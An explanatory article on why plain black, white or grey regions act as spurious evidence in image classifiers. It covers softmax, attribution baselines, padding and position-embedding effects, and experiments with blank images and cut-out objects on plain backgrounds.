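# Uniform backgrounds as spurious evidence in image classifiers

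## What it means for a blank region to count as evidence

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. A patch of plain black, grey or white in a photograph shows a person nothing, but for many classifiers it counts as evidence, because it raises the scores of some classes and lowers those of others. This matters because many methods for explaining a classifier's output paint part of an image one colour, on the assumption that the painted area gives the classifier no evidence.

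A researcher can test whether a classifier relied on part of a photograph by blacking out that part and running the classifier again. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out scattered squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and the output of ResNet-50, a widely used network, changed from flatworm to crossword puzzle. The squares were meant to stand for missing content, but they added evidence for a different class.

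### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each storing its colour as a few numbers. A classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to compute a class score (or logit) for each class. The standard version of ImageNet, the collection used in most research in this area, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023). A network trained on it therefore produces 1,000 scores for every picture, whatever the picture shows.

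Class scores can be negative and have no fixed total, so a last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the softmax exponentiates each score to make it positive, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that they add up to one. The order of the classes stays the same, and the class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for cat, chicken and dog yield "chicken".

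Because the probabilities must add up to one, the classifier cannot answer "nothing". *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs that receives a photograph of a cactus and has to divide all its probability between cat and dog. The model would have to do the same with an all-black image. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that traditional classifiers put every input into one of the classes they have. Research on open-set recognition tries to add the option of rejecting inputs that belong to no known class.

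Such a classifier comes closest to reporting "nothing" when it gives every class the same probability, which for ImageNet is 0.001. Even this output is ambiguous, because the cat-and-dog model may return 0.5 and 0.5 for a picture that contains neither animal and, according to the same review, for one that clearly contains both. The softmax preserves only the differences between scores, so two equally high scores produce the same probabilities as two equally low ones.

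### Two kinds of network

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 processes an image with filters. A filter is a small square of numbers that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies those numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds the products. The sum is large where the pixels match the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, explains that because the network uses the same filter at every position, a pattern gives the same response wherever it appears. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's results, so it draws on a wider area of the image. Near the end, most such networks average the responses over the whole image and compute the class scores from the averages. The filters also produce responses in a uniform region, and those responses enter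 the averages too. Jain and colleagues observe that the filters need an unbroken grid, so a researcher cannot leave a hole in the image for the network to ignore.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. An image 224 pixels wide and high, cut into patches 16 pixels wide and high, gives 196 of them. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. It also adds one extra token that corresponds to no patch. A series of layers then updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from the others, which is called self-attention, and the network computes the class scores from the final state of the extra token. *Transformers for Vision*, also in Dive into Deep Learning, describes the design in full. A patch of plain grey becomes a token like any other. But because the tokens form a set and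 each carries its own position, the network can run without all of them. A researcher can therefore leave some patches out of the computation entirely, a technique called token dropping that has no equivalent in an ordinary convolutional network.

### Why explanations need a stand-in for absent content

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to the model's output, usually for one class. Researchers draw the scores as bright and dark areas to see which parts of the image the prediction depended on. Two methods for making these maps recur in the literature on blank regions.

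LIME divides the image into small regions of similar pixels and makes many copies of it, each with a different random selection of regions greyed out. It records the probability of the class for every copy, then fits a weighted sum that predicts this probability from the list of regions still visible. The weights become the saliency map. The fill is whatever replaces the hidden regions. LIME usually uses grey, but the fill can also be black, random noise, a blurred copy of the original pixels or new content from an image generator.

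Integrated gradients, the other method, compares the photograph with a second image, called the baseline, that is meant to represent the absence of everything in the photograph. The method blends from the baseline to the photograph in small steps. At each step, it measures how strongly the class score responds to a slight change in each pixel. It adds up these measurements for each pixel and multiplies the total by the difference between that pixel's values in the two images. Each score in the resulting map is relative to the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the map.

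Much of the literature uses the word "baseline" for fills as well. "Zero" is also ambiguous, because the colour it represents depends on preprocessing. A pixel value of zero is black in the raw image, but researchers commonly subtract the average colour of the training photographs before an image enters the network. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that an input of zeros then usually corresponds to a middling grey.

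Saliency maps can look convincing and still be wrong about the model, so perturbation tests check them by changing the image and measuring the model's output. In the most common test, deletion, the tester replaces the pixels with the highest saliency with a fill, then the next highest, until only fill is left. If the map is good, the score of the predicted class should fall quickly. In insertion, the tester starts from an image made only of fill and restores the pixels with the highest saliency first, and a good map should lead to a quick rise in the score. Each test therefore starts or ends with an image that has no original pixels, and the model's class scores for that image affect the result.

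All these procedures compare a model's output when a feature is present with its output when that feature is absent. One can delete a word from a sentence, and in the game theory behind integrated gradients, a player is either in a coalition or out of it. But one can't remove a pixel from an image in this way, because every pixel position must hold some value, and every value is a colour that could have been in the photograph.

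*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, illustrates the difficulty with a medical model that has blood sugar among its inputs. The model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, so using zero to mark a missing measurement, though it seems natural, describes a patient who could not be alive. Black pixels may cause a similar but less extreme problem, since they can represent either a missing image or something dark, such as a night sky or a car's paint.

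Zero is still a common baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of test cases for explanation methods, uses it by default because it is "typically considered a neutral choice". *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) includes integrated gradients with a zero baseline among the methods it compares, but uses a blurred image for its deletion and insertion tests.

### Scenery, blank regions and removed regions

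People who discuss backgrounds in image classification often run together three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

Natural scenery helps predict the class. Cars tend to stand on roads, and a network can exploit that. Mucsányi and colleagues use a highway behind a car as their example of a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with the label in the training data but doesn't cause it. Another common example is a classifier that mistook huskies on snow for wolves because it took snow in the background as evidence for "wolf". In both cases the background contains something real. A person who knew the training photographs and saw a similar one with the wolf cut out could often guess the class correctly from the snow.

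The claim that a uniform region helps predict the class is stranger, because such a region has no objects or texture, only a colour. It could be true in two different ways. The first is a learned association. If most training photographs of some household product had a plain white background, white would be a clue to that product, just as snow was to wolves. The second is an arbitrary response. If no training photograph contained a large expanse of flat magenta, the network would still have to rank all its classes when given one, and the ranking might not reflect any regularity in the photographs. "Spurious evidence" covers both cases, although only a learned association is a spurious cue in the textbook's sense.

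The remaining claim, that removing a region changes the prediction, is easy to establish but hard to interpret. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that painting over an object removes what the region showed, but also adds a new colour and leaves an outline, which can itself be evidence (a mask cue) whatever the colour. Their examples show how the colour and the outline can mislead. When they blacked out the prairie grouse, a brownish bird, in photographs of it, ResNet-50 frequently classified the pictures as black grouse, so the fill made the loss of the bird look more damaging than it was. A black shape with the outline of a pair of sunglasses may still be classified as sunglasses, even though every pixel of the sunglasses is gone, so the outline makes their loss look less damaging than it is.

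Jain and colleagues call changes like these missingness bias, because they come from how a region was removed rather than from the loss of its content. A uniform region that favours some class is one source of this bias, but there are others, so a biased result alone is weak evidence about the colour. In the flatworm example, the scattered black squares look much like a crossword grid, and that pattern probably explains the crossword answer more than the blackness does. To find out what a uniform colour contributes, an experimenter has to keep the outline fixed and vary the colour, or remove the outline and present the colour alone.

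### Neutral for one class and neutral for all

A fill that carried no evidence would be neutral in one of two senses. An input is neutral for a given class if it gives the model no evidence for or against that class. A much stricter requirement is that the input be neutral for every class at once.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) adopt the demanding version for deletion and insertion, arguing that an image made entirely of fill should lead the model to score all classes nearly equally. They gave eight such images, some uniform and some not, to a version of ResNet-50, and it made confident predictions for several of them. They attribute this to researchers having picked the usual fills because these look empty to people, whereas what is empty for a network depends on its architecture and training data. If they are right, no colour is neutral in general, because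 whether an image is neutral depends on the model.

Some explanations need a baseline that favours one class instead of a neutral one. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) studies models that sort digitised microscope slides of tissue into those with a tumour and those without. To explain why a model classified a slide as tumorous, the method takes its baseline from slides without a tumour. This baseline is deliberately strong evidence for the healthy class, because the explanation is meant to show what separates the two kinds of slide. The paper rejects a baseline of zeros because the model receives numerical summaries instead of pixels, and zeros might have an unintended meaning in those summaries. It also rejects the dataset average, which often favours the more common class.

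The softmax makes each class's probability depend on the scores of all the classes, so a blank region can change a class's probability without changing its score. Suppose a model has three classes, cat, chicken and dog, with equal scores, so that each has a probability of one third. If a black patch raises the chicken score by two and leaves the other scores unchanged, the probability of cat falls from 33 to about 11 per cent. A saliency map or perturbation test for "cat" would show no effect of the patch if it tracked scores and a large effect if it tracked probabilities. A claim that a colour is neutral for a class is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the experimenter measured scores or probabilities.

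## Why a uniform image is seldom neutral: arguments from architecture and training

A classifier applies the same arithmetic to a plain grey image as to a photograph. The grey image is neutral across ImageNet's 1,000 classes only if all of them receive equal scores. The usual designs give no reason to expect this, and training can push the scores further apart.

### A uniform image in a convolutional network

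Suppose every pixel of an image has the grey value 0.5 and a network slides a 3×3-pixel filter across it. Away from the edges, the filter covers nine identical pixels, so its response is the same at each of these positions. If the filter's nine weights add up to 0.6, the weighted sum is 0.3. Most networks then add a constant learned in training, called a bias term. With a bias of 0.1, the response at every interior position is 0.4.

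At the edges, the filter extends beyond the image, so networks usually surround the image with a border of zeros, called zero padding, to give the filter something to multiply. At the left edge, the left column of the filter's weights falls on these zeros. If that column adds up to 0.3, only the other 0.3 counts, and the response is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.25. The first layer's output therefore has a frame that was not in the image.

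An image of zeros has no frame in the first layer, because the padding and the pixels have the same value. The response everywhere is just the bias, 0.1. But the next layer receives a field of 0.1s surrounded by new zeros, and a second filter with the same weights and bias gives 0.16 in the interior and 0.13 at the left edge. A black image has a frame from the first layer on, because the usual preprocessing makes zero the average colour and black a set of negative numbers.

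In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) gave an input of zeros to a network that finds traffic lights in road scenes, and averaged the responses of all the filters in each layer. The first layer's average was uniform. The second had a frame one pixel wide, with lower values at the left border and higher values at the other three. The frame thickened in later layers and began to spread inwards from the eighth. Zero padding caused the frame. When a network instead fills the border by mirroring the nearest values, a uniform input stays uniform in every layer. Mirroring does not make the input neutral, however, because the bias terms remain.

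Filters can also use the frame of zeros unevenly. ResNets shrink their grid of responses five times, and with the standard image size of 224 by 224 pixels, the filters in the layers that do this use only the zeros at the top and left. Alsallakh and colleagues avoided this by training on images of 225 by 225 pixels, which also raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.65 to 76.01 per cent.

A network's responses to a blank image vary enough across the image to reveal where each response came from. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, trained a small extra module to predict horizontal position from trained networks' responses to photographs, then tested it on entirely black and white images. The predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.99 for both colours with ResNet-152, and at 0.75 for black and 0.87 for white with the older VGG16. When the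 module worked directly on the blank images, without a network's responses, it scored zero. On ordinary photographs, removing the zero padding from VGG16 cut the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) reports that training significantly strengthens the pattern caused by padding.

Averaging near the end of the network discards the layout of the frame but keeps its contribution and that of the bias terms. Each class score is a weighted sum of these averages, with different weights for each class. An average of 0.15 adds 0.3 to the score of a class with a weight of 2 and subtracts 0.15 from the score of a class with a weight of −1. ResNet-50 has 2,048 such averages, and the classes would score equally only if their weighted sums were all equal.

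The traffic-light detector shows how the weights turn a frame into evidence. It gives each location one score for "traffic light" and another for "background". When the input was all zeros, a band near the top had raised background scores and lowered traffic-light scores. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute this to the different weights for the two categories. The effect carried over to real scenes, where the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light in that band a score of only 7 per cent, but found it easily when they shifted the picture up or down.

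A larger uniform area contributes more to the averages. Islam and colleagues pasted small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection at random positions on plain canvases. They trained a separate ResNet-18 for each canvas colour, so the colour was familiar to the network and unrelated to the class. On their largest canvas, the photograph covered 1/169 of the area. Networks without padding classified 78.8 per cent of the photographs correctly on black, which was zero in this experiment, 48.7 per cent on the average colour and 24.9 per cent on white. Islam and colleagues think the other canvases created stray responses around the edges of the photograph. With zero padding, accuracy was between 79.7 and 81.7 per cent on all three colours, so a network can learn to classify photographs well despite a plain surround if it was trained on that surround.

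An input of zeros is exactly neutral for one kind of network. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that if a network has no bias terms and each of its nonlinear steps turns zero into zero, an input of zeros gives every class a score of zero. They add, without giving figures, that the scores are often close to zero even in networks with biases, and they consider a zero baseline reasonable, "although arbitrary". Picard and colleagues' finding that ResNet-50 makes confident predictions for several blank-looking images counts against relying on the claim about near-zero scores. ResNet-50's filters have no bias terms, but each is followed by batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored average and adds a learned constant, and so has the same effect as a bias.

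### A uniform image in a vision transformer

A vision transformer needs no padding when its patches cover the image exactly. It multiplies each patch's pixel values by a matrix of learned weights and adds a bias. In the formula in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a patch of zeros therefore becomes the bias, which is generally not zero.

In a uniform image, all 196 patches produce the same list of numbers, *u*. Adding the position numbers gives the tokens *u* + *p*₁, *u* + *p*₂, …, *u* + *p*₁₉₆, which differ only by position. *Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10* (2025) makes the same point with an example in which, without position, a patch from a white T-shirt would be indistinguishable from a patch from a white bag.

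Without position embeddings, the patch tokens of a uniform image would stay identical through every layer, because self-attention would give each of them the same mixture. The class scores would still depend on *u*, and therefore on the colour. Position embeddings also influence the scores, because they make the tokens differ and so affect how much each contributes to the mixtures. This influence is modest for photographs. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reports an ImageNet accuracy of 64.2 per cent with position embeddings and 61.4 per cent without, using five labelled examples per class. In a uniform image, however, position embeddings are the only source of differences between patch tokens.

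In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave an all-zero input to DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabeled photographs. The final patch tokens formed a clear spatial pattern, similar to the one that appeared alongside image content when the input was a real photograph. The pattern was absent in a version of DINOv2 trained without position embeddings.

More recent work suggests that the strength of this effect depends on the type of training. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tried to predict each patch's position from its final token, using 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same in every direction. DINOv2's tokens accounted for at least 80 per cent of the variation in position (R² ≥ 0.8). The effect was also present in DINOv3, which encodes relative instead of absolute positions. It was much weaker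 in DeiT, a transformer trained on class labels, and in CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. Yang and colleagues had seen patterns in both CLIP and a later version of DeiT, but they were looking for any regular pattern, whereas Pawlowsky and colleagues measured smooth gradients across the image.

Both studies show that a blank image still produces patterns in the patch tokens. Neither measured class scores, so they don't show which classes score higher as a result. The scores are computed from the extra token, and the patterns affect the prediction only through their influence on that token.

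### Why one colour cannot suit a thousand classes

Once a network is trained, its scores for a uniform image depend only on the colour, which consists of three numbers: the amounts of red, green and blue. If there are *K* classes and the colour is *c*, neutrality for every class requires

*s*₁(*c*) = *s*₂(*c*) = … = *s*ₖ(*c*), where the last score is that of class *K*.

This gives *K* − 1 separate equations. With two classes, there is one equation and three free values, so a whole surface of colours may satisfy it. Three classes may leave a curve, and four may leave isolated colours. With five or more classes, there are more equations than free values, and in general no colour satisfies them all. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999 equations.

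"In general" allows for exceptions, such as a network without biases that scores every class zero on a black image. A developer could also train a network to give equal probabilities for black images. Without some such cause, exactly equal scores would be a coincidence that a slight change in the network's weights would undo. The argument does not show how unequal the scores will be. Some colour could leave all 1,000 nearly equal, and checking this for a particular model requires measuring its scores on blank images. The argument also applies only to uniform images. An ordinary colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 free values, so counting them does not rule out a neutral input that is not uniform, and some methods of choosing a baseline search for one.

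Neutrality is much easier to achieve for a single class. The class's probability only has to equal a reference level, such as 1/*K*, the probability it would have if the model favoured no class. This gives one equation with three unknowns, the colour's channel values. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if one colour puts the probability above the level and another puts it below, any gradual path between them must include a colour that meets it exactly. But a colour that is neutral for one class may not be neutral for another, and some classes may have no neutral colour.

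A model with three classes and only grey images shows all of this. Let *g* be the grey value, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose that the scores are 2 − 2*g* for cat, 2*g* for chicken and always 0.5 for dog. The softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Grey value | Scores (cat, chicken, dog) | Cat | Chicken | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 2, 0, 0.5 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| 0.43 | 1.14, 0.86, 0.5 | 44% | 33% | 23% |
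| 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 38% | 38% | 23% |
| 0.57 | 0.86, 1.14, 0.5 | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| 1 (white) | 0, 2, 0.5 | 10% | 74% | 16% |

Making all three scores equal means satisfying two equations by adjusting only the grey value. No grey does this, since the scores for cat and chicken are equal at 0.5, those for cat and dog at 0.75, and those for chicken and dog at 0.25. If the reference level is one third, a grey of about 0.57 is neutral for cat and one of about 0.43 is neutral for chicken. No grey is neutral for dog, because its probability never exceeds 23 per cent. That probability varies with the grey value even though the dog score does not.

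### Three explanations for the class a model predicts

The counting argument explains why a blank image will favour some classes, but not which ones. There are three candidate explanations for which classes it favours, and they predict different results when an experimenter changes the model, or changes the colour or shape of the blank area.

| Explanation | Different models | Different colours | Different mask shapes |
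|---|---|---|---|
| Learned association | Agree if their training images had similar backgrounds | The class changes in line with the backgrounds in the training images | Little effect; persists when the whole image is uniform |
| Arbitrary response | Often disagree, even if they differ only in their random starting weights | The class may change, with no link to the training images | No consistent effect; can occur when the whole image is uniform |
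| Mask cue | Agree if they have learned to recognise the same shape | Little effect while the area stands out from its surroundings | The class changes with the shape; disappears when the whole image is uniform |

Agreement between models is weak evidence by itself, because either a learned association or a mask cue could produce it. Suppose several networks classify a photograph as an envelope when a white rectangle is painted over it. They may have learned that envelopes are white, or they may be responding to the rectangle. Painting the rectangle blue and then replacing it with a white circle would help separate these explanations. Testing an entirely white image would also help, because it has no outline except for the frame that padding creates in a convolutional network.

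The explanations can also combine. In Jain and colleagues' example, the black squares that changed a prediction from flatworm to crossword puzzle matched a crossword in both pattern and colour. A model might also associate a class with smoothness instead of a particular colour, if the training photographs of that class contained large areas without texture. Models would then predict the same class for many colours, even with no mask. An experimenter therefore has to examine the training images or, better, control them to confirm a learned association.

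### Digits on black and white backgrounds

The most direct evidence that a network can learn such an association comes from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. In *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, Du (2023) inverted the colours of the digits 0 to 4 in the training set, making them black on white, and left 5 to 9 white on black. The background therefore indicated whether a digit was in the low or high group, but not which digit it was. The shape alone was enough to identify every digit.

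Du trained a ResNet-18 on 5,000 images of each digit, then tested it on all ten digits in both colour schemes. It consistently classified images with a white background as 0 to 4 and images with a black background as 5 to 9. The digit's shape only affected which of those five digits the network chose. It usually classified a 4 on a black background as a 9, and a 3 on a black background as a 5. The reverse errors were also common. A simpler network without filters behaved the same way.

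The background may dominate partly because it varies so little. *Predicting with High Correlation Features* (2019), which also uses digits with coloured backgrounds, argues that networks learn low-variance features first and that a single colour is such a feature. In Du's training set, the handwritten 4s differed from one another but always had the same background.

Du inverted the strokes together with the background, so the background may not account for the whole effect. All the test images contained digits. The paper charts correct and incorrect predictions but gives no overall percentage. The association was also perfect, which is rare in photographs. Du cautions that such an extreme order of priority may be hard to observe outside synthetic data.

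A network can learn to rely on shape rather than background colour when some digits appear in both colour schemes. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a convolutional network trained on ordinary MNIST images correctly classified 28.3 per cent of inverted ones. The experimenters then added inverted images of nine digits to the training set and tested the network on inverted images of the tenth. Accuracy rose to 97.7 per cent, whereas a network that relied on the background would have ruled out the tenth digit because it had never appeared in those colours during training. The simpler type of network, without filters, scored 0 per cent on the same test. The convolutional network succeeded only with batch normalisation, so the result depends on the network's design as well as its training images.

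An unfamiliar background can also disrupt a network that has had no chance to associate it with anything. In ordinary MNIST, every digit has the same background colour, so the colour doesn't help distinguish between digits. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* (2021) nevertheless found that a standard network's accuracy, averaged over six runs, fell from 99.1 per cent on the original images to 29.0 per cent on inverted ones. The spread between runs was 0.2 points for the original images and 10.1 for the inverted ones. The training images didn't determine how the networks would respond to inverted digits, and these results are roughly what arbitrary responses would produce, though accuracy alone doesn't show whether the runs predicted different digits.

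Training on varied images largely removes the problem for digits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers got worse at recognising digits on coloured backgrounds the longer they trained on the original images, while classifiers trained with a program that changed the background colour scored above 99 per cent. But these images all contained a digit. A network that has learned to ignore background colour when a digit is present may still give unequal scores when there is none.

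### Learning a colour that predicts nothing

In Du's experiment, the background helped predict the digit. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can also learn a background that doesn't help predict the class. The proof is for a small two-class network with one layer of units between input and output. Each input combines core features, which determine the class, with background features, whose strength is independent of the class. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the input. If the sum is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs zero.

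Early in training, many units become active for nearly all examples of one class and hardly any of the other. Training changes a unit's weights only on examples that activate it. Examples of the unit's own class increase its weight on a background feature, and examples of the other class decrease it. The feature is equally strong in both classes, so these changes would cancel if both classes activated the unit equally often. But suppose the feature's average strength is 0.5, the classes are equally common, and the unit is active for 95 per cent of its own class and 5 per cent of the other. The average push on the weight is then roughly 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.225 upwards. The unit gradually comes to detect its class and the background together.

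Zhang and colleagues prove that the trained network makes almost no errors on data like its training data but does badly when the background features change sign. They also prove that the effect does not occur in a linear network, where no unit is inactive and the pushes cancel. In simulations, the effect persisted with other nonlinear units and with a different training procedure.

To look for the effect in a deeper network, they added brick-red padding to the photographs in CIFAR-10 and shrank the results to the original size. This padding consists of visible red pixels in the image, unlike the zeros that a network adds around it. The red had no relation to the class. They trained one ResNet-32 on the original photographs and another on the padded ones, then generated pictures of the patterns that the filters in the 31st layer responded to. The pictures from the second network differed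 clearly in colour and contained areas of red. This evidence is visual and comes from one pair of networks, with a perturbation chosen to make such pictures possible. It shows that the red reached a late layer, but they did not measure its effect on the class scores or test an entirely red image.

If red did affect the scores, its effect would be between a learned association and an arbitrary response. The training photographs would contain red, but no regularity in them would link it to a class. An all-red image would favour whichever classes had units that happened to become most sensitive to red, and those classes might differ between networks with different starting weights.

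Large models may handle such backgrounds differently. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a model trained on a sufficiently diverse collection still represents irrelevant features, but in a way that interferes less with the useful ones. As preliminary support, they compared a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 trained only on photographs, paintings and cartoons of seven kinds of object. They predicted a picture's style from CLIP's internal representation with an error of 0.19 per cent, against 1.02 per cent for the ResNet-50. CLIP therefore retained more information about style, yet recognised objects in sketches more accurately, at 85.7 against 76.5 per cent. CLIP's training data were also far larger and may have included many sketches, so diversity is only one possible reason. If the conjecture is right, a large model would still represent a plain red background, but its final layer could more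 easily learn to ignore it.

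## Tests with whole blank images and objects on plain backgrounds

The simplest way to test whether a classifier treats a colour as evidence for a class is to give it an image containing only that colour. An experimenter can also place a cut-out object on a plain background of that colour and check whether the classifier still recognises the object, which tests the colour's influence when there is real evidence for a class.

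### A black image alone

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, gave an entirely black image to VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They were looking for an input that would give every class the same probability, 0.001, to use as a baseline for integrated gradients and similar methods. VGG19 instead assigned 0.076 to matchstick, 0.057 to nematode (a kind of worm) and 0.03 to digital clock. Its lowest probability was about 0.00001. The paper also gives the highest probability as 0.76, which conflicts with the figure for matchstick and is probably a misplaced decimal point.

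Matchstick received a probability of 0.076, which is 76 times what a model with no preference among the 1,000 classes would give it. The highest probability was about 7,600 times the lowest, a difference of 8.9 between the class scores. Black is clearly not neutral for every class in this network, but 0.076 is far from a confident prediction, and the three leading classes together received only about 16 per cent of the probability. The confident predictions that Picard and colleagues got from ResNet-50 suggest that the strength of the response varies with the network and the image.

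The leading classes may reflect a learned association with dark backgrounds. People often photograph burning matches and glowing clock digits in the dark, and some microscope images of worms have black backgrounds. However, Lerma and Lucas did not check the training photographs, and it is easy to invent an explanation for three classes after seeing that they scored highest. A stricter test would rank the classes in advance by how much black their training photographs contain, then compare this ranking with the scores of several networks trained from different random starting weights. If darkness links matchsticks to the black image, the matchstick class should lose its lead when the image is white.

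VGG19's response to black is also easy to change. Lerma and Lucas adjusted the black image's pixels to make the class probabilities more even. The result still looked black, with values between −5 and 5.25 on a scale where white is 255, but the highest probability had fallen to 0.0036 and the lowest had risen to 0.0001. Random changes of the same size might have very little effect. Two images can therefore look equally black to a person while one is much closer to neutral than the other. This does not conflict with the argument that no single colour is likely to suit a thousand classes, because the adjusted image is not uniform.

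This experiment covers one colour and one convolutional network, so it cannot show how the favoured classes change with the colour or whether vision transformers respond similarly. Testing both would take little computation. Nine levels each of red, green and blue give 729 uniform images, less than a thousandth of the number of photographs in ImageNet's training set. Recording each network's 1,000 class scores for every image would show which colours come closest to neutral and whether different networks favour the same classes.

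### Seemingly blank pieces of photographs

A blank wall in a photograph contains traces of the lighting and camera, unlike a computer-generated black image. The wall's exact brightness depends on the lighting, and its pixels vary slightly because of noise in the camera's sensor. If someone photographed all the examples of a class in one session, a classifier could use these traces to identify the class even from areas that look empty.

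Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, looked for such signals in nine image collections. From each image they cut a 20×20-pixel piece, too small for a person to identify the object. Most of the pieces came from the centre of the image, and only some looked blank. The program Wndchrm calculated 2,885 measurements of each piece, including texture, edges and brightness. It discarded the 85 per cent that separated the classes least well and classified each test piece by its similarity to the training pieces. Model and Shamir repeated every experiment 20 times with different random splits into training and test images.

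Accuracy was above chance for all nine collections. These are some of the results:

| Collection | Source of the piece | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 689 classes | Centre | 0.15% | 0.69% |
| PASCAL | Centre | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Caltech 101 | Centre | 1% | 4.5% |
| COIL-100 | Centre | 1% | 70.6% |
| NEC Animals | Centre | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| NEC Animals | Bottom right corner | 1.7% | about 33.7% |

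The corner pieces from NEC Animals are the best evidence about blank regions. That collection has a standardised background, and the corners contained no part of any object. The pieces looked much alike to the eye, yet the program identified the class about 20 times as often as chance would. With larger corner pieces, 200 by 200 pixels, accuracy rose to 45.5 per cent. The higher figure for COIL-100 is weak evidence about blank regions, because its makers had removed the background and the central pieces showed the surface of the object.

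The signal was much weaker for ImageNet. Each run had 12 test images for each of 689 classes, or 8,268 in total. An accuracy of 0.69 per cent means about 57 correct answers, compared with 12 expected from guessing. Some of the image pieces also showed part of the object, so even this small advantage may not have come from blank areas.

Model and Shamir suspect that differences between photography sessions explain much of the effect in collections made under controlled conditions. The room might have been slightly darker when someone photographed one object, or the camera's sensor might have been warmer. A further experiment supports the idea that the signal comes from the collection rather than the objects. The program had to tell cars from animals using small pieces of images from four collections, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. It scored between 62.7 and 72.6 per cent when the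 training and test pieces came from the same collection, and between 48.4 and 52.1 per cent when they came from different collections. Fur or car paint should have helped in both cases, but a collection's lighting and camera would help only within that collection.

These results show that the images contain a signal, but not that any particular image classifier uses it. Model and Shamir trained their program on the small pieces alone, so it had nothing else to learn from. A network trained on whole photographs can learn to recognise the objects, and may never rely on a faint difference in the brightness of a corner. An experimenter could test this by exchanging the blank areas of photographs from different classes and running the trained network on the results. The network relies on the signal only if its predictions or scores change with the exchanged areas.

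An area that looks blank is not truly uniform, because it contains sensor noise. Painting over a wall with its average colour would remove any class signal in the noise but keep any signal in the average brightness. The accuracy figures do not show which of these carries the signal.

Later work applies this approach to neural networks. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) recommends classifying blank background parts to reveal hidden bias in a collection. Many photographs have no blank background, so the paper also proposes transforming the whole image, for example with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Such transformations affect recognisable context differently from the background signal, which helps to separate the two. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*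 (2025) warns that similar signals may also be present in the area the object covers, so removing the background may leave some of the bias in place.

### Objects on black, white and noise

Experiments with cut-out objects usually aim to measure how much a classifier depends on scenery. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a set of test images in which the background has been removed or replaced. One version leaves the object on black. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) compared 32 networks and found that more powerful networks were more influenced by the background when the object was hidden, but also better at recognising the object when the background was gone. A test with a single background colour, such as the black version of ImageNet-9, cannot separate the effect of removing the scenery from the effect of the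 colour that replaces it.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects cut out of ImageNet photographs. They used existing outlines to cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes, a collection they called ImageNet-OOC1k. They placed the objects on black, on white and on 1/f noise, a random texture in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones. The models included older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, newer ones such as ConvNeXt, several families of vision transformer, and CLIP.

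Replacing the natural background with black, white or noise lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points, averaged over the three replacements, in six representative models: three vision transformers, two convolutional networks and CLIP. For all 35 models, accuracy varied little between the three replacements, whether the correct class had to be the top prediction or only among the top five. Bersch and colleagues chart the results for each background but give no exact figures.

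The 12 to 16 points cannot all be attributed to the loss of useful scenery. The object also had a hard, unnatural edge, because each pixel belonged either entirely to the object or entirely to the background, and some of the outlines were imperfect. These problems affected the black, white and noise versions alike. A large effect specific to black or white should have made accuracy differ between the versions. If flat areas strongly favoured some wrong class whatever their colour, accuracy should have been lower on black and white than on noise, which is not uniform.

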